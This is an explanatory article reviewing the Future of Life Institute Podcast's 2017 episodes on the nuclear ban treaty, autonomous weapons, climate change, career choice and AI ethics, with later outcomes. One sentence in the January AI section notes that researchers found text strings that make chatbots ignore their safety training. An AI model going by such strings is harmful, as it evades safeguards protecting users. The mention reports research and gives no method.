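# The Future of Life Institute Podcast in 2017: Asilomar and the nuclear ban

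## The podcast, its host and the year's episodes

The Future of Life Institute Podcast is an interview show about technologies that could do harm on a global scale, mainly artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear weapons and biotechnology. It also covers climate change. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce such risks, produces it. In 2017 Ariel Conn, who ran FLI's media and outreach, hosted twelve episodes, which total a little over nine hours. FLI supported a treaty banning nuclear weapons, which the United Nations negotiated that year. It also published the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of twenty-three principles for AI research, ethics and long-term issues that came out of a conference it held in California in January.

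FLI was then a young organisation with hardly any staff. Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* dates its founding to March 2014, but The Irish Times gives 2013. The five founders were the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the DeepMind researcher Viktoriya Krakovna, Meia Chita-Tegmark of Tufts University and the physicist Anthony Aguirre. A first donation of $10 million from Elon Musk allowed FLI to start giving grants for AI safety research in 2015. According to the *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017), FLI spent $2.6 million in 2016, most of it on 37 research teams and only 7 per cent on outreach. An unpaid board and volunteers did most of the administration. Spending fell to $2 million in 2017, according to the *FLI 2017 Annual Report* (2018), with 26 per cent going to outreach and education, mainly the website and educational videos.

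Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute General Support* explains why the funder gave FLI $100,000 towards its work in 2016. Open Philanthropy admired FLI's first AI safety conference but doubted that the articles FLI had published so far would do much to improve press coverage. It acknowledged that the effort was new and that its impression could be wrong. FLI then had two people working on communications, at a cost of about $150,000 a year, and its monthly podcast did not begin until autumn 2016.

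In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Ariel Conn*, Conn recalls earning an English degree and working in advertising and marketing for a few years, then returning to university for physics and geophysics and spending some time studying earthquakes. She oversaw FLI's media and outreach from 2015 to 2019. She said that FLI covered so many issues that it was impossible to keep up, and that the subject matter could be "a bit of an emotional drain".

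The Future of Life Institute had put out occasional interviews since December 2015. Two of its first monthly episodes foreshadowed 2017. The October 2016 episode was about nuclear winter, and its show notes open with the UN vote to begin talks on a nuclear weapons ban. The November episode was about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human making that decision.

By 2017 Conn usually had two guests, and the conversations ran from 35 minutes to just under an hour. The Future of Life Institute feed's description of the February episode credits Tucker Davey, her colleague on FLI's core team of six, as editor. FLI posted transcripts on its website, some of them edited. In the transcript of the April episode, *Climate Change with Brian Toon and Kevin Trenberth*, Conn told readers that she had edited the discussion for clarity and brevity and added comments of her own.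 A note on the same page says that the interviews "do not necessarily represent FLI's opinions or views".

That disclaimer fits some months better than others. FLI's own people appear in five of the twelve episodes, twice as the only guests. The feed's description of the August episode, on Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, opens with praise for the book from Musk, who supported FLI. In November Conn argued that Musk's remarks on AI usually sounded more reasonable in context than in the press, while disclosing that he supported FLI.

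### The twelve episodes

The dates here are the original ones in the Future of Life Institute podcast feed. FLI's web pages sometimes give different dates. For example, the page for the Maynard and Stilgoe interview gives 29 November, a day earlier than the feed. No episode is dated May because that month's episode was delayed to 1 June.

| Date (2017) | Guests | Subject | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
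| 31 January | Ian Goodfellow (OpenAI), Richard Mallah (FLI) | AI breakthroughs of 2016 | 54 |
| 28 February | Beatrice Fihn (International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons), Susi Snyder (PAX, a Dutch peace organisation) | The coming UN talks on a nuclear ban | 41 |
| 31 March | Ryan Jenkins (philosopher), Matt Scherer (attorney) | Law and ethics of AI | 58 |
| 27 April | Brian Toon (University of Colorado), Kevin Trenberth (National Center for Atmospheric Research) | Climate change | 47 |
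| 1 June | Mark Riedl (Georgia Tech); then scientists, politicians and citizens, among them Congresswoman Barbara Lee | Creative AI; support for a nuclear ban | 44 |
| 30 June | Richard Moyes (Article 36, a British campaign group), Miriam Struyk (PAX) | Banning nuclear and autonomous weapons | 41 |
| 31 July | Anthony Aguirre (FLI), Andrew Critch (UC Berkeley) | Predicting the future | 58 |
| 29 August | Max Tegmark (FLI) | His book *Life 3.0* | 35 |
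| 29 September | Rob Wiblin, Brenton Mayer (80,000 Hours) | Choosing a career that does the most good | 59 |
| 31 October | Joshua Greene (Harvard), Iyad Rahwan (MIT) | AI ethics and the trolley problem | 45 |
| 30 November | Andrew Maynard (Arizona State), Jack Stilgoe (University College London) | Balancing the risks of new technologies | 35 |
| 21 December | The FLI team | The year in review | 37 |

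Six of the titles mention AI and three mention a nuclear ban. None names the Asilomar Principles, which come up in the feed's descriptions only in December. After the conference, though, Conn began a series of articles on the Principles, and the Future of Life Institute's *FLI April, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) alone carried three of her interviews with people who had signed them. The podcast covered the nuclear treaty much more than the Principles, although FLI is now better known for the Principles.

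In its report on 2017, the Future of Life Institute put the podcast's audience at "tens of thousands of people" but gave no figures for single episodes. Nearly a million people visited FLI's website that year, and *Slaughterbots*, its short film about autonomous weapons, drew around 60 million views, so the podcast was one of its smaller channels. Its listeners also seem to have been largely persuaded already. Conn told her April guests she assumed that most of the audience accepted human-caused climate change, and in September that most listeners knew of FLI's concern about AI safety.

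The *FLI December, 2017 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2018) listed the year's top podcasts, starting with the Tegmark episode, followed by those with Goodfellow and Mallah, the climate scientists, 80,000 Hours, and Scherer and Jenkins. None of the three episodes on the nuclear ban made the list. It is unclear from the newsletter whether the order reflects listening figures or the staff's taste. The Irish Times later recommended the show as "a fascinating podcast with great interviewees" in connection with a conversation between Tegmark and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

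Conn continued to host the monthly show through 2018 (Kumar, 2019, *FLI December, 2018 Newsletter*). Her colleague Lucas Perry launched a sister programme, the AI Alignment Podcast, in April 2018. Gus Docker is now the host and director, according to the podcast's *About* page (Future of Life Institute).

### Existential risk

These varied subjects are linked by existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk gives much the same definition in the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*. His example of an extinction risk is an asteroid strike like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs. For a lasting loss of potential, he suggests a nuclear war or extreme climate change that people survive, but that leaves them struggling to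 rebuild civilisation. Including this second kind of risk in the definition strengthens the case for covering climate change on the podcast.

Conn described FLI's job more plainly in the Future of Life Institute's *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017), an edited transcript, as making sure that society "doesn't accidentally kill itself with technology". She said almost everyone she told was glad somebody was working on it, but people disagreed about how likely each danger was, who should deal with it and how much money it deserved. The two sets of guests on the April and September episodes, which belong to neither the nuclear campaign nor the AI interviews, were far apart on the question of money.

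### April: climate change and nuclear winter

Conn lived in Boulder, Colorado, and for the April episode, released in the month of Earth Day and the March for Science, she visited two climate scientists there. They talked largely about how long it would take for action to affect the climate. One of them, Trenberth, estimated that replacing energy infrastructure takes 20 or 30 years and that the oceans respond about 20 years after that, so a serious effort begun in 2017 would show its effects around four decades later. He thought warming could reach two degrees Celsius above preindustrial levels by about 2060 at the current rate.

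Toon explained how long carbon dioxide stays in the air. The gas takes roughly 50 years to come into balance with the oceans. Older reports gave that figure as its lifetime, and some readers wrongly concluded that it would then be gone. About a fifth of what a car emits today will still be in the air in thousands of years, and turning the excess into limestone, which finally removes it, takes perhaps 100,000 years. Waiting until the damage is obvious is therefore a poor strategy. Both men wanted a price on carbon, though Toon doubted that the United States would adopt one.

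Neither forecast extinction. When asked about runaway warming, Toon saw no possibility of it happening suddenly in the near term. But he warned that at around 20 degrees above the present average, people could no longer shed body heat outdoors, and that large parts of the planet might become uninhabitable well before any ocean boiled.

Conn then turned to what she called "the other climate change", nuclear winter, which Toon had discussed on the show the previous October. Smoke from burning cities rises into the stratosphere, where its soot absorbs sunlight and cools the surface below. Toon's group estimated that a war between the United States and Russia, in which they used their existing weapons on cities, would bring ice-age temperatures within a year and stop farming in the mid-latitudes for several years, possibly a decade or more. Even a war between India and Pakistan, which Toon said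 had about 400 warheads between them, could push temperatures lower than at any time since the end of the last ice age.

Toon expected most of the deaths to come from hunger. He said the world stores about 60 days' worth of food and copes with a failed harvest in one country by shipping grain from another. This doesn't work when every exporter loses its crop at once. The estimates came from his own group, and they depend on the cities burning and the smoke rising high enough to stay in the atmosphere. Conn did not ask Trenberth, who was in the room, for his opinion of them.

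### September: which problem deserves a career

Wiblin and Mayer worked for 80,000 Hours, a research group that advises talented graduates on how to do the most good with their careers. The name refers to the length of a career, at 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. The group is part of effective altruism, a social movement that tries to answer such questions with evidence and analysis. The transcript of the Future of Life Institute's episode, *80,000 Hours with Rob Wiblin and Brenton Mayer*, is machine-made and doesn't label the speakers, so readers have to work out from context which guest is talking.

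Mayer and Wiblin looked for the work where one more capable person would make the most difference. Mayer, who had trained as a doctor, estimated that a doctor in a rich country adds five to ten years of healthy life for each year worked. Few professions beat that, but he thought that work on reducing existential risk probably would, because so few people do it. He would have liked to see more academic papers each year on preventing human extinction than on dung beetles. Wiblin added the most important reason, that most of the people anyone could help have not been born yet. He acknowledged the weakness of this approach, which is that someone who works to prevent nuclear war and then sees a year without one gets "basically no signal at all" about whether the work helped.

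The group compares problems by how large, how solvable and how neglected they are. Conn asked about AI, nuclear weapons, biotechnology and climate change. The guests gave no numbered ranking, but AI clearly came out well. Wiblin called making AI systems do what people intend "one of the most valuable things that really anyone can do", and held up as a model Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI and now the head of Anthropic. Wealthy donors had already taken an interest in the field, so it needed skilled people more than money. Wiblin wanted machine-learning researchers first, and also policy experts who could work out how to stop governments or companies from skimping on safety in a race to be first. For most people, earning a high salary to donate it was not his top suggestion in this field. The focus on AI has since grown stronger. The 80,000 Hours podcast, which Wiblin had just started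 with episodes planned on all four problems, is now billed as a show about AI.

In biotechnology, Wiblin recommended work on detecting new diseases early. He said the authorities in Hong Kong and Singapore had contained SARS because they caught it in time, and that a month later it might have been impossible to contain. The emergence of Covid-19 a little over two years later supported his point.

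Mayer ranked climate change last of the four in the standard case because it was less neglected, with the world already spending something like $300 billion a year on it. His ranking doesn't much conflict with the April episode, because Toon and Trenberth were describing how much harm warming will do, while Mayer was asking what one extra person could add to a crowded field. He made an exception for the worst outcomes, citing an estimate of about a 10 per cent chance of warming above 4.8 degrees, and he favoured research into geoengineering, deliberate interference with the climate to cool the planet, before anyone felt forced to try it. Wiblin was warier, because the technique is cheap enough for a single medium-sized country to go ahead alone, and making it respectable might add more danger than it removed. Toon had objected in April that dimming the sun does nothing about the carbon dioxide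 that is making the oceans more acidic.

Wiblin said nuclear weapons were the problem the guests knew least about, and they were the one on which he and Conn disagreed. His main fear was an accidental all-out war between the United States and Russia or China. Conn spoke in favor of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons and the treaty that the UN had adopted in July. Wiblin replied that he was not convinced by total disarmament, because the big powers could rebuild their arsenals within months, and the fear that a rival might do so first could leave everyone less secure. He preferred better warning systems, better communication between governments, and forces able to survive an attack, so that no leader has to decide within minutes. He would even have welcomed more Russian nuclear submarines, since they can hide and retaliate weeks later. Conn still favored cutting the number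 of weapons, and Wiblin agreed only about land-based missiles, which he called a waste of money.

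## The campaign to ban nuclear and autonomous weapons

In September, Wiblin told Conn that he was not convinced by total disarmament. The UN had adopted the treaty banning nuclear weapons two months earlier, and FLI had spent half the year campaigning for it. Three earlier episodes had argued for a ban, and every guest who discussed it was in favour, so Conn had to raise the objections herself.

### February: a ban without the nuclear powers

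In October 2016 the United Nations voted to open talks in March 2017 on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *UN Nuclear Weapons Ban with Beatrice Fihn and Susi Snyder* (2017) is an edited transcript of Conn's conversation with two of the campaign's organisers a month before the talks. Fihn was executive director of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of about 450 organisations. Snyder ran the nuclear disarmament programme at PAX and was the main author of *Don't Bank on the Bomb*, a series of reports on who finances the companies that make the weapons.

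They wanted a simple treaty that would ban states from making, possessing, acquiring, transferring or using nuclear weapons, or helping anyone else do so. Earlier agreements had regulated the weapons without outlawing them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, let five states keep their arsenals in return for a promise to disarm, with no deadline. Fihn considered it a great success because only four more countries went on to build the bomb. But it left nuclear weapons legal for some states and illegal for others. Treaties already prohibited chemical and biological weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Snyder added that no one could cope with the aftermath of a nuclear attack. She thought that even a small detonation in the port of Rotterdam would have effects around the world.

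Conn put the obvious difficulty to them. The United States and Russia owned most of the weapons and did not look likely to sign, so what would happen once the treaty passed? Snyder's answer was mainly about money:

1. The treaty prohibits making and possessing nuclear weapons, and also assisting anyone who does. Governments that join can treat finance as a form of assistance.
2. The legal ban strengthens the stigma on the weapons. Campaigners speak of stigmatization, which means making a weapon so unacceptable that states, firms and banks avoid it even where no treaty binds them.
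3. Banks and pension funds withdraw. Snyder said the ones she had talked to were "waiting and aching for a clear prohibition", because the existing rules were too fuzzy to build a policy on. Many have their headquarters in countries that she expected to join.
4. The manufacturers lose finance. Every nuclear-armed state was modernising its arsenal, most of them through private contractors, so the loss would reach countries that had refused to sign.

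The last step is the weakest. Defence contractors get most of their revenue from government orders, and a government that wants a missile can pay for it without a Dutch pension fund. In Russia and China, state-owned enterprises build most of the weapons, and a foreign bank's ethics policy has little effect on them, so the mechanism, if it works at all, will work first on Western democracies.

Fihn said a ban would also put pressure on the allies of the nuclear powers. Five European countries (Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey) had American nuclear weapons on their soil, and the other members of NATO, along with Japan, South Korea and Australia, relied on American weapons for protection. Many of these governments liked to think of themselves as promoters of disarmament, and a ban would make them choose publicly between disarmament and nuclear protection. If Norway, one of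 the safest and richest countries in the world, needs nuclear protection, she asked, why shouldn't people in Iran or Lebanon have it too?

Both women drew confidence from the earlier campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. The United States never signed the landmine treaty, but Fihn said it had announced a few years earlier that it would comply everywhere except in Korea, and that the market for the weapons had almost disappeared. The treaty against cluster munitions came into force in 2010. Neither the United States nor Russia joined, yet in 2016 the American manufacturer Textron announced that it would stop making them. Fihn attributed this to the growing stigma and to the difficulty of raising money after banks had pulled out. In both cases, a treaty changed the behaviour of those it did not bind. But an army can replace a cluster bomb with another kind of bomb, and several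 governments believe that their survival depends on nuclear weapons, which none believes of landmines.

Conn had noticed on a map of the October vote that most of the opposition came from the Northern Hemisphere. Fihn saw this as "a big fight for equality". She compared the campaign with the movements for civil rights and women's suffrage and against apartheid, in which people without power organised and demanded change because those with power would never give it up voluntarily. That was why ICAN wanted to go ahead without the nuclear states. Diplomats from very small European countries had told her that the 130 or so states on the other side were insignificant, though these included Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria. The comparison explains the strategy well, but civil rights campaigners won laws that courts and police could enforce against their opponents, whereas a treaty binds only the states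 that join it.

Fihn thought there was still a chance that some nuclear-armed states would come to the talks. China, India and Pakistan had abstained in the October vote, and North Korea, to her surprise, had voted in favour. China and India had also just attended a meeting on the rules of procedure. Snyder, who lived in the Netherlands, was pleased that the Dutch government had promised to take part.

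### June: the scientists speak up

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI May, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) describes the second half of the next nuclear episode, released on 1 June, as highlights from two months of interviews. Conn recorded many of them at conferences and receptions, with audible background noise. The institute's *Creative AI with Mark Riedl & Scientists Support a Nuclear Ban*, also an edited transcript, is closer to a campaign broadcast than to an interview, and the speakers mostly give short, unchallenged statements.

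Martin Chalfie, a biologist at Columbia University, told the story of Osamu Shimomura, with whom he shared the 2008 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 1945 Shimomura was 16 and had to leave school to work in a factory for the Japanese war effort. The factory was in a valley, and the mountains between it and Nagasaki protected him when the atomic bomb destroyed the city. He went in to rescue and care for survivors. Later he discovered green fluorescent protein, which lets biologists watch processes inside living cells.

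The physicist Frank von Hippel of Princeton explained how a nuclear bomb works. A splitting plutonium nucleus releases two or three neutrons, which split two more nuclei, and so on. Within about a hundred doublings, which take roughly a millionth of a second, a kilogram of plutonium has split. In a modern weapon, this explosion triggers a fusion reaction, which raises the yield from about 10,000 tons of TNT to hundreds of thousands. Hans Kristensen, who tracks arsenals for the Federation of American Scientists, said there were nearly 15,000 nuclear weapons in the world, 95 per cent of them American or Russian. He said the largest American bomb was almost a hundred times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Jonathan King, a molecular biologist at MIT, said radiation first stops survivors' bodies from replacing blood cells and skin, so they become anaemic and their burns do not heal,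 and that cancers follow years later.

Von Hippel's main fear was an accident. The United States and Russia keep missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack, and a false alarm or a hacker could set them off. He thought this had probably always been the greatest danger, and that most people wrongly assumed it had ended with the Cold War. Wiblin said much the same in September but drew a different conclusion. The risk of accidents doesn't by itself justify a ban, because taking the missiles off alert would remove much of that risk and leave the arsenals in place.

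Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor who had worked on the subject for at least 25 years, argued that no legitimate form of government can include an arrangement that lets one person kill many millions. She distinguished this objection from the dangers she said people already understand, which are accidents and the possibility that terrorists or hackers might get hold of a weapon. A British and a French nuclear submarine had collided under the ocean, for example, and the United States had once mistakenly sent Taiwan missile triggers instead of helicopter batteries. The physicist Zia Mian, von Hippel's colleague, added that no nuclear-armed country had ever asked its citizens whether they wanted to be defended in this way. Better warning systems cannot answer either objection, because both would hold even if the weapons never went off by accident.

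Fabian Hamilton, then the British Labour Party's shadow minister for peace and disarmament, explained most clearly how stigma was supposed to work. He said that when a country bans smoking in public places, people keep smoking but have to go outside to do it, and many eventually quit. He expected the treaty to work slowly and lead to further treaties. The analogy makes the treaty look slightly stronger than it was, because smoking bans apply to smokers, whereas the states about to adopt the treaty had no nuclear weapons.

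FLI also collected signatures for an open letter, which it delivered on 27 March to Elayne Whyte Gómez, the Costa Rican ambassador who presided over the talks, according to its *FLI March, 2017 Newsletter* (2017). More than 3,000 scientists had signed by then. The total later reached 3,700 from 100 countries, including Stephen Hawking, former US defence secretary William Perry and 30 Nobel laureates. In *An Open Letter from Scientists*, the signatories said they had a special responsibility because scientists had invented the weapons. They warned that as few as a thousand detonations might cause a nuclear winter.

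In June, FLI showed the delegates a five-minute video with statements from Perry and several laureates, including two neuroscientists and a biologist (Kumar, 2017, *FLI June, 2017 Newsletter*). Tegmark wrote in Scientific American's *Why 3,000 Scientists Think Nuclear Arsenals Make Us Less Safe* that scientists see the nuclear situation differently from politicians because they like to think in probabilities and megatons. Scientists can speak with authority about what the weapons do, but most of the signatories knew no more than other well-informed citizens about whether a treaty would reduce the number of weapons.

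### The case for deterrence

None of these episodes included a defender of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France defended them in a joint statement by their UN ambassadors on 7 July 2017, the day the treaty passed. They credited nuclear deterrence with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than 70 years. They argued that states hold these weapons because of threats from other states, and that a ban that does nothing about those threats will not eliminate a single weapon. They pointed to North Korea, which was testing missiles that summer. They also warned that the treaty would divide countries that needed to stand together, and said they would never join it.

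This is a serious argument. The great powers fought two world wars within about thirty years and have not fought another since they acquired nuclear weapons. Fear that any large war could destroy their own cities is at least a plausible reason. This explanation also fits Wiblin's worry that a disarmed world might be less stable.

Conn asked Fihn and Snyder what they said to people who think the weapons are still necessary. Snyder said she asked them when it would be legitimate to destroy a whole city, and that nobody had yet given her an answer. Defenders of deterrence can answer that the weapons exist so that no one will ever use them. Fihn responded to this argument by saying that a threat works only if the other side believes it, so governments have to be ready to carry it out and keep missiles that can launch within minutes. She thought it naive to expect this to go on forever without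 an accident, a mistake or a leader losing his temper. She also said the weapons make their owners targets, while a country like Senegal is unlikely to face a nuclear attack.

Fihn's reply gets stronger the further ahead one looks. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 63 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would be under 10 per cent. The dispute depends heavily on the true figure, which nobody knows, and also on how many large conventional wars deterrence has prevented, which none of the guests tried to estimate. Snyder attributed the seventy years without nuclear use to the horror of the weapons, while the three governments attributed the seventy years without a great war to the fear of retaliation. There has been only one such period, so history can't easily show who is right.

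A person can accept everything Fihn and Snyder said about the danger and still doubt that this treaty would reduce it. They made predictions about this, and after nine years we can check some of them.

### The treaty's record

The treaty passed by 122 votes to one, with Singapore abstaining. The Netherlands, whose participation Snyder had looked forward to, voted against it. None of the nuclear-armed states took part in the talks, so Fihn's hopes for China and India were not fulfilled. ICAN received the Nobel Peace Prize that December for its work on the treaty, and by January 2018 more than 50 countries had signed it.

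The treaty came into force in January 2021. 75 countries have now ratified it and another 26 have signed, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Daily Sitka Sentinel. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from its first review conference, which ended in New York on 4 December 2026. So did the countries under American nuclear protection, as Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) noted. Fihn had expected that having to choose publicly between the treaty and nuclear weapons would put a lot of pressure on these allies, but none of them has joined so far.

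The financial part of the forecast has proved somewhat more accurate. In January 2018 ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, announced that it would sell its holdings in nuclear weapons producers. Snyder's *Don't Bank on the Bomb* project counted 329 financial institutions with substantial investments in such companies in its 2018 report and 260 in its early 2025 report, though the two reports did not cover exactly the same companies. The later report still found more than $500 billion in shares and bonds, and the modernisation programmes went ahead. Some banks have divested, as Snyder predicted, but there is little sign that this has delayed any weapons.

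The number of warheads has fallen since Kristensen spoke, from nearly 15,000 to about 12,300 in early 2025, by the Federation of American Scientists' count. The ban treaty contributed little to this decline, which comes largely from the United States and Russia dismantling weapons they had already retired, a process that began long before 2017. China roughly doubled its arsenal between 2017 and early 2025, to about 600 warheads. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

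The precedents have also weakened. The United States began supplying Ukraine with cluster munitions in 2023, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty. Stigma had restrained these governments while they felt safe. The same problem applies to nuclear weapons, which governments are least willing to give up when they feel threatened.

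At the review conference the parties, by consensus, rejected what they called "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also expressed alarm at the growing reliance on deterrence and the modernisation of arsenals, in effect admitting that the trend is against them. To help victims, they set up a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by more than 2,000 nuclear tests with governments and organisations offering help, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for assistance and clean-up. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) shows Snyder, now ICAN's director of programmes, at the closing press conference.

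Melissa Parke, who now leads ICAN, told reporters that the conference had already influenced the nuclear powers. Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before, and France had just widened its compensation law. If she is right, the treaty has some effect on states outside it, as Fihn predicted, though so far on their treatment of victims of past tests rather than on their weapons.

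The parties also called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, because AI in command and early-warning systems could raise the risks. In 2017 the campaigners had treated nuclear weapons and machine decision-making as separate problems with the same remedy.

### From nuclear weapons to killer robots

Richard Moyes and Miriam Struyk recorded their episode less than two weeks before the nuclear ban treaty passed. Moyes ran the British group Article 36, had worked closely with ICAN and had helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Struyk, programmes director at PAX, had played a leading part in the campaign against cluster munitions. In the Future of Life Institute's heavily edited transcript, *Banning Nuclear and Autonomous Weapons with Richard Moyes and Miriam Struyk* (2017), they argue that campaigners can do for autonomous weapons what they had done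 for other weapons, this time before the weapons cause a humanitarian disaster.

Moyes and Struyk both said that much depends on how one defines an autonomous weapon, since some existing weapons already do a lot by themselves. Moyes addressed this with a phrase he had coined, "meaningful human control", which starts from what people must continue to do, however capable the machine. He accepted that armed forces would automate more and more of their work, but he wanted people to keep control of how a weapon identifies its targets, how it applies force and over what period. The period matters because a commander who releases a drone to search a wide area for a week has, in effect, approved attacks on people nobody has yet seen.

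The phrase "meaningful human control" has been useful to campaigners partly because hardly anyone will argue against it, but it doesn't settle difficult cases. For example, a soldier who has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by software is making a decision, but it is hard to say whether that control is meaningful.

When Conn asked how to ban a weapon before it had caused harm, Moyes cited lasers designed to blind people, which states prohibited in 1995 out of concern that they would become a normal part of the battlefield. That ban is a good precedent for acting early, but a weak one for autonomous weapons. Blinding lasers were a single type of device that armies could do without, whereas engineers can add autonomy to almost any drone, missile or gun, and the leading military powers want it.

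Conn then raised the strongest argument for autonomous weapons, that machines might make better decisions than soldiers and so kill fewer civilians. Struyk replied that earlier weapons had failed to do what their makers promised. She said the claim came mainly from industrialised states likely to use the weapons first, and suggested asking them how they would feel if someone used such weapons against their own soldiers. Moyes doubted that anyone could sort people in a war into legitimate targets and others as neatly as the claim requires. He said the machine would act on labels, inside a "micro bureaucracy of algorithms". He added that violence has to stay somewhat messy if people are to keep seeing it as a problem.

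Struyk's question exposes a double standard, but it doesn't show that the claim about civilians is false. Whether the claim is true depends on how the machines perform, and in 2017 there was little evidence either way. Moyes's doubt about the labels is the better answer to it. His last point is harder to accept, because if a machine did kill fewer civilians, he would be accepting more civilian deaths so that the rest of society kept a clear view of war.

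At that time 19 states had called for a ban and more than 70 were discussing the subject at the UN in Geneva, where the next meeting had just been cancelled for lack of money. In November, ahead of a UN meeting, the AI researcher and FLI adviser Stuart Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a film FLI had helped make about fictional palm-sized drones that hunt and kill people. Kumar pointed out that many of the technologies in it already existed.

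ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that governments in Geneva agreed in November 2026 to continue talks on a possible accord for two more years without committing to binding rules, a decision that Fihn, who now heads Lex International, called "pushing the can down the road". About 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the forum decides by consensus of its 128 members. Some observers now suggest negotiating in another forum, as campaigners against landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons did, but the resulting treaty would probably not include the countries that are building autonomous weapons.

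## How guests described AI and its risks

Moyes and Struyk wanted to stop one use of AI. The other guests who discussed AI in 2017 mostly assumed it would spread and disagreed about which effects deserved attention first. Goodfellow and Greene worried most about lost jobs, and Jenkins about decisions that nobody could explain. Tegmark and Critch looked ahead to machines that outdo people at everything, while Maynard and Stilgoe thought this distant prospect already got too much attention.

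### January: beyond copying people

The first episode reviewed the AI breakthroughs of 2016 (full transcript in Conn, 2017, *AI Breakthroughs with Ian Goodfellow and Richard Mallah*). In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, had beaten Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go. A Go player has hundreds of possible moves on each turn, against about thirty in chess, so no computer can work through every possible game. Mallah explained that AlphaGo combined two neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples. One proposed promising moves and the other estimated the chance of winning from a position, so the program had to explore only a few thousand continuations.

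Goodfellow was most excited that AlphaGo had practised against itself. From 2012 to 2015, he said, the big advances had come from copying people, for example by learning from millions of photos that people had labelled. A program that plays itself can become better than anyone it could copy. His own invention, the generative adversarial network, also relies on a contest, in which one network makes images, a second tries to tell them from real photographs, and both improve. Mallah expected forged audio and video to get better too and wanted more research on detecting them, and by the end of the year people were using the word "deepfake" for such forgeries.

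Researchers had also learned to trick image recognition with physical objects. Oddly coloured glasses could fool a face-recognition system, and Goodfellow and his colleagues had made grainy pictures that controlled what a system recognised through a camera. He valued this work as "a concrete path" to studying how to control more powerful AI. Such attacks have been a useful model of that larger problem, partly because nobody has fully worked out how to prevent them. Researchers later used related methods to find strings of text that make chatbots ignore their safety training.

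Goodfellow worried most about employment. He thought automating the work of millions would create many losers and a few people who "win big", and he hoped for a way to share the gains but did not propose one. Mallah agreed, and was also slightly concerned about how fast systems were becoming general, meaning able to do tasks they had seen little or nothing of before. He could list about 200 safety techniques and wondered when developers should have to apply all of them, though he thought AI had not reached that point yet. AI companies now set such thresholds in their own policies, which they can rewrite.

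Goodfellow expected AI to become more democratic once systems could learn from a few examples, because small organisations would no longer need enormous data sets. Language models can now pick up many tasks from a few examples, but only after training on a huge amount of text, at a cost that few organisations can afford.

### March: who answers for a machine's decision

Ryan Jenkins, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, called a decision moral if it distributes benefits and burdens. He said AI was already making such decisions in ways people could not follow. In the Future of Life Institute's *Law and Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a heavily edited transcript, he gave the example of software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Judges can use the score when setting bail or a sentence. Jenkins said the news organisation ProPublica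 had found the software wrong about half the time. He said it overestimated the threat from black defendants and underestimated the threat from white ones, although race was not among its 137 or so inputs.

ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) supports Jenkins's main point, but he overstated two details. The score was right about 61 per cent of the time. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated 44.9 per cent of black defendants as higher risk, against 23.5 per cent of white defendants. ProPublica compared the scores with later arrests, not sentences, so its audit couldn't confirm Jenkins's claim that black defendants were getting longer sentences because of the software.

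The company that made the software replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for either race. Researchers soon proved that when two groups have different rearrest rates, an imperfect score cannot satisfy both standards of fairness. Someone has to choose between the standards, even if the software is transparent.

Matt Scherer, an attorney who wrote about AI and the law, pointed out that legal systems assign responsibility to people. A defendant could appeal against a sentence, but Scherer saw no clear way to hold an AI system's designers accountable for a pattern in sentencing. He considered transparency the best safeguard available, though not a complete one. He worried that if machines made most of the important decisions in medicine, law and finance, people might understand every system and still have little control over their society. Kulveit and colleagues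 later developed a similar worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

Jenkins and Scherer were less sure than the campaigners that autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves. In a machine-made transcript of the Future of Life Institute's *Law and Ethics of AI with Ryan Jenkins and Matt Scherer*, Jenkins says it is extremely hard to pinpoint the problem with a robot that kills fewer civilians than human soldiers do. He still had sympathy for a world without such weapons, because otherwise only rich countries would have them. Scherer feared their speed, because once only a machine can react in time to another machine's attack, a human soldier is like an archer in the Second World War. This is a problem for Moyes's "meaningful human control", since an army that insists on it may lose to one that doesn't.

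Scherer generally distrusted industries that write their own rules, but he was hopeful about AI because its largest companies seemed unusually open. He expected governments to be the greater obstacle to transparency. The companies' openness did not last, and in 2023 OpenAI refused to disclose the size or design of its GPT-4 model, partly because of competition.

### June: learning manners from stories

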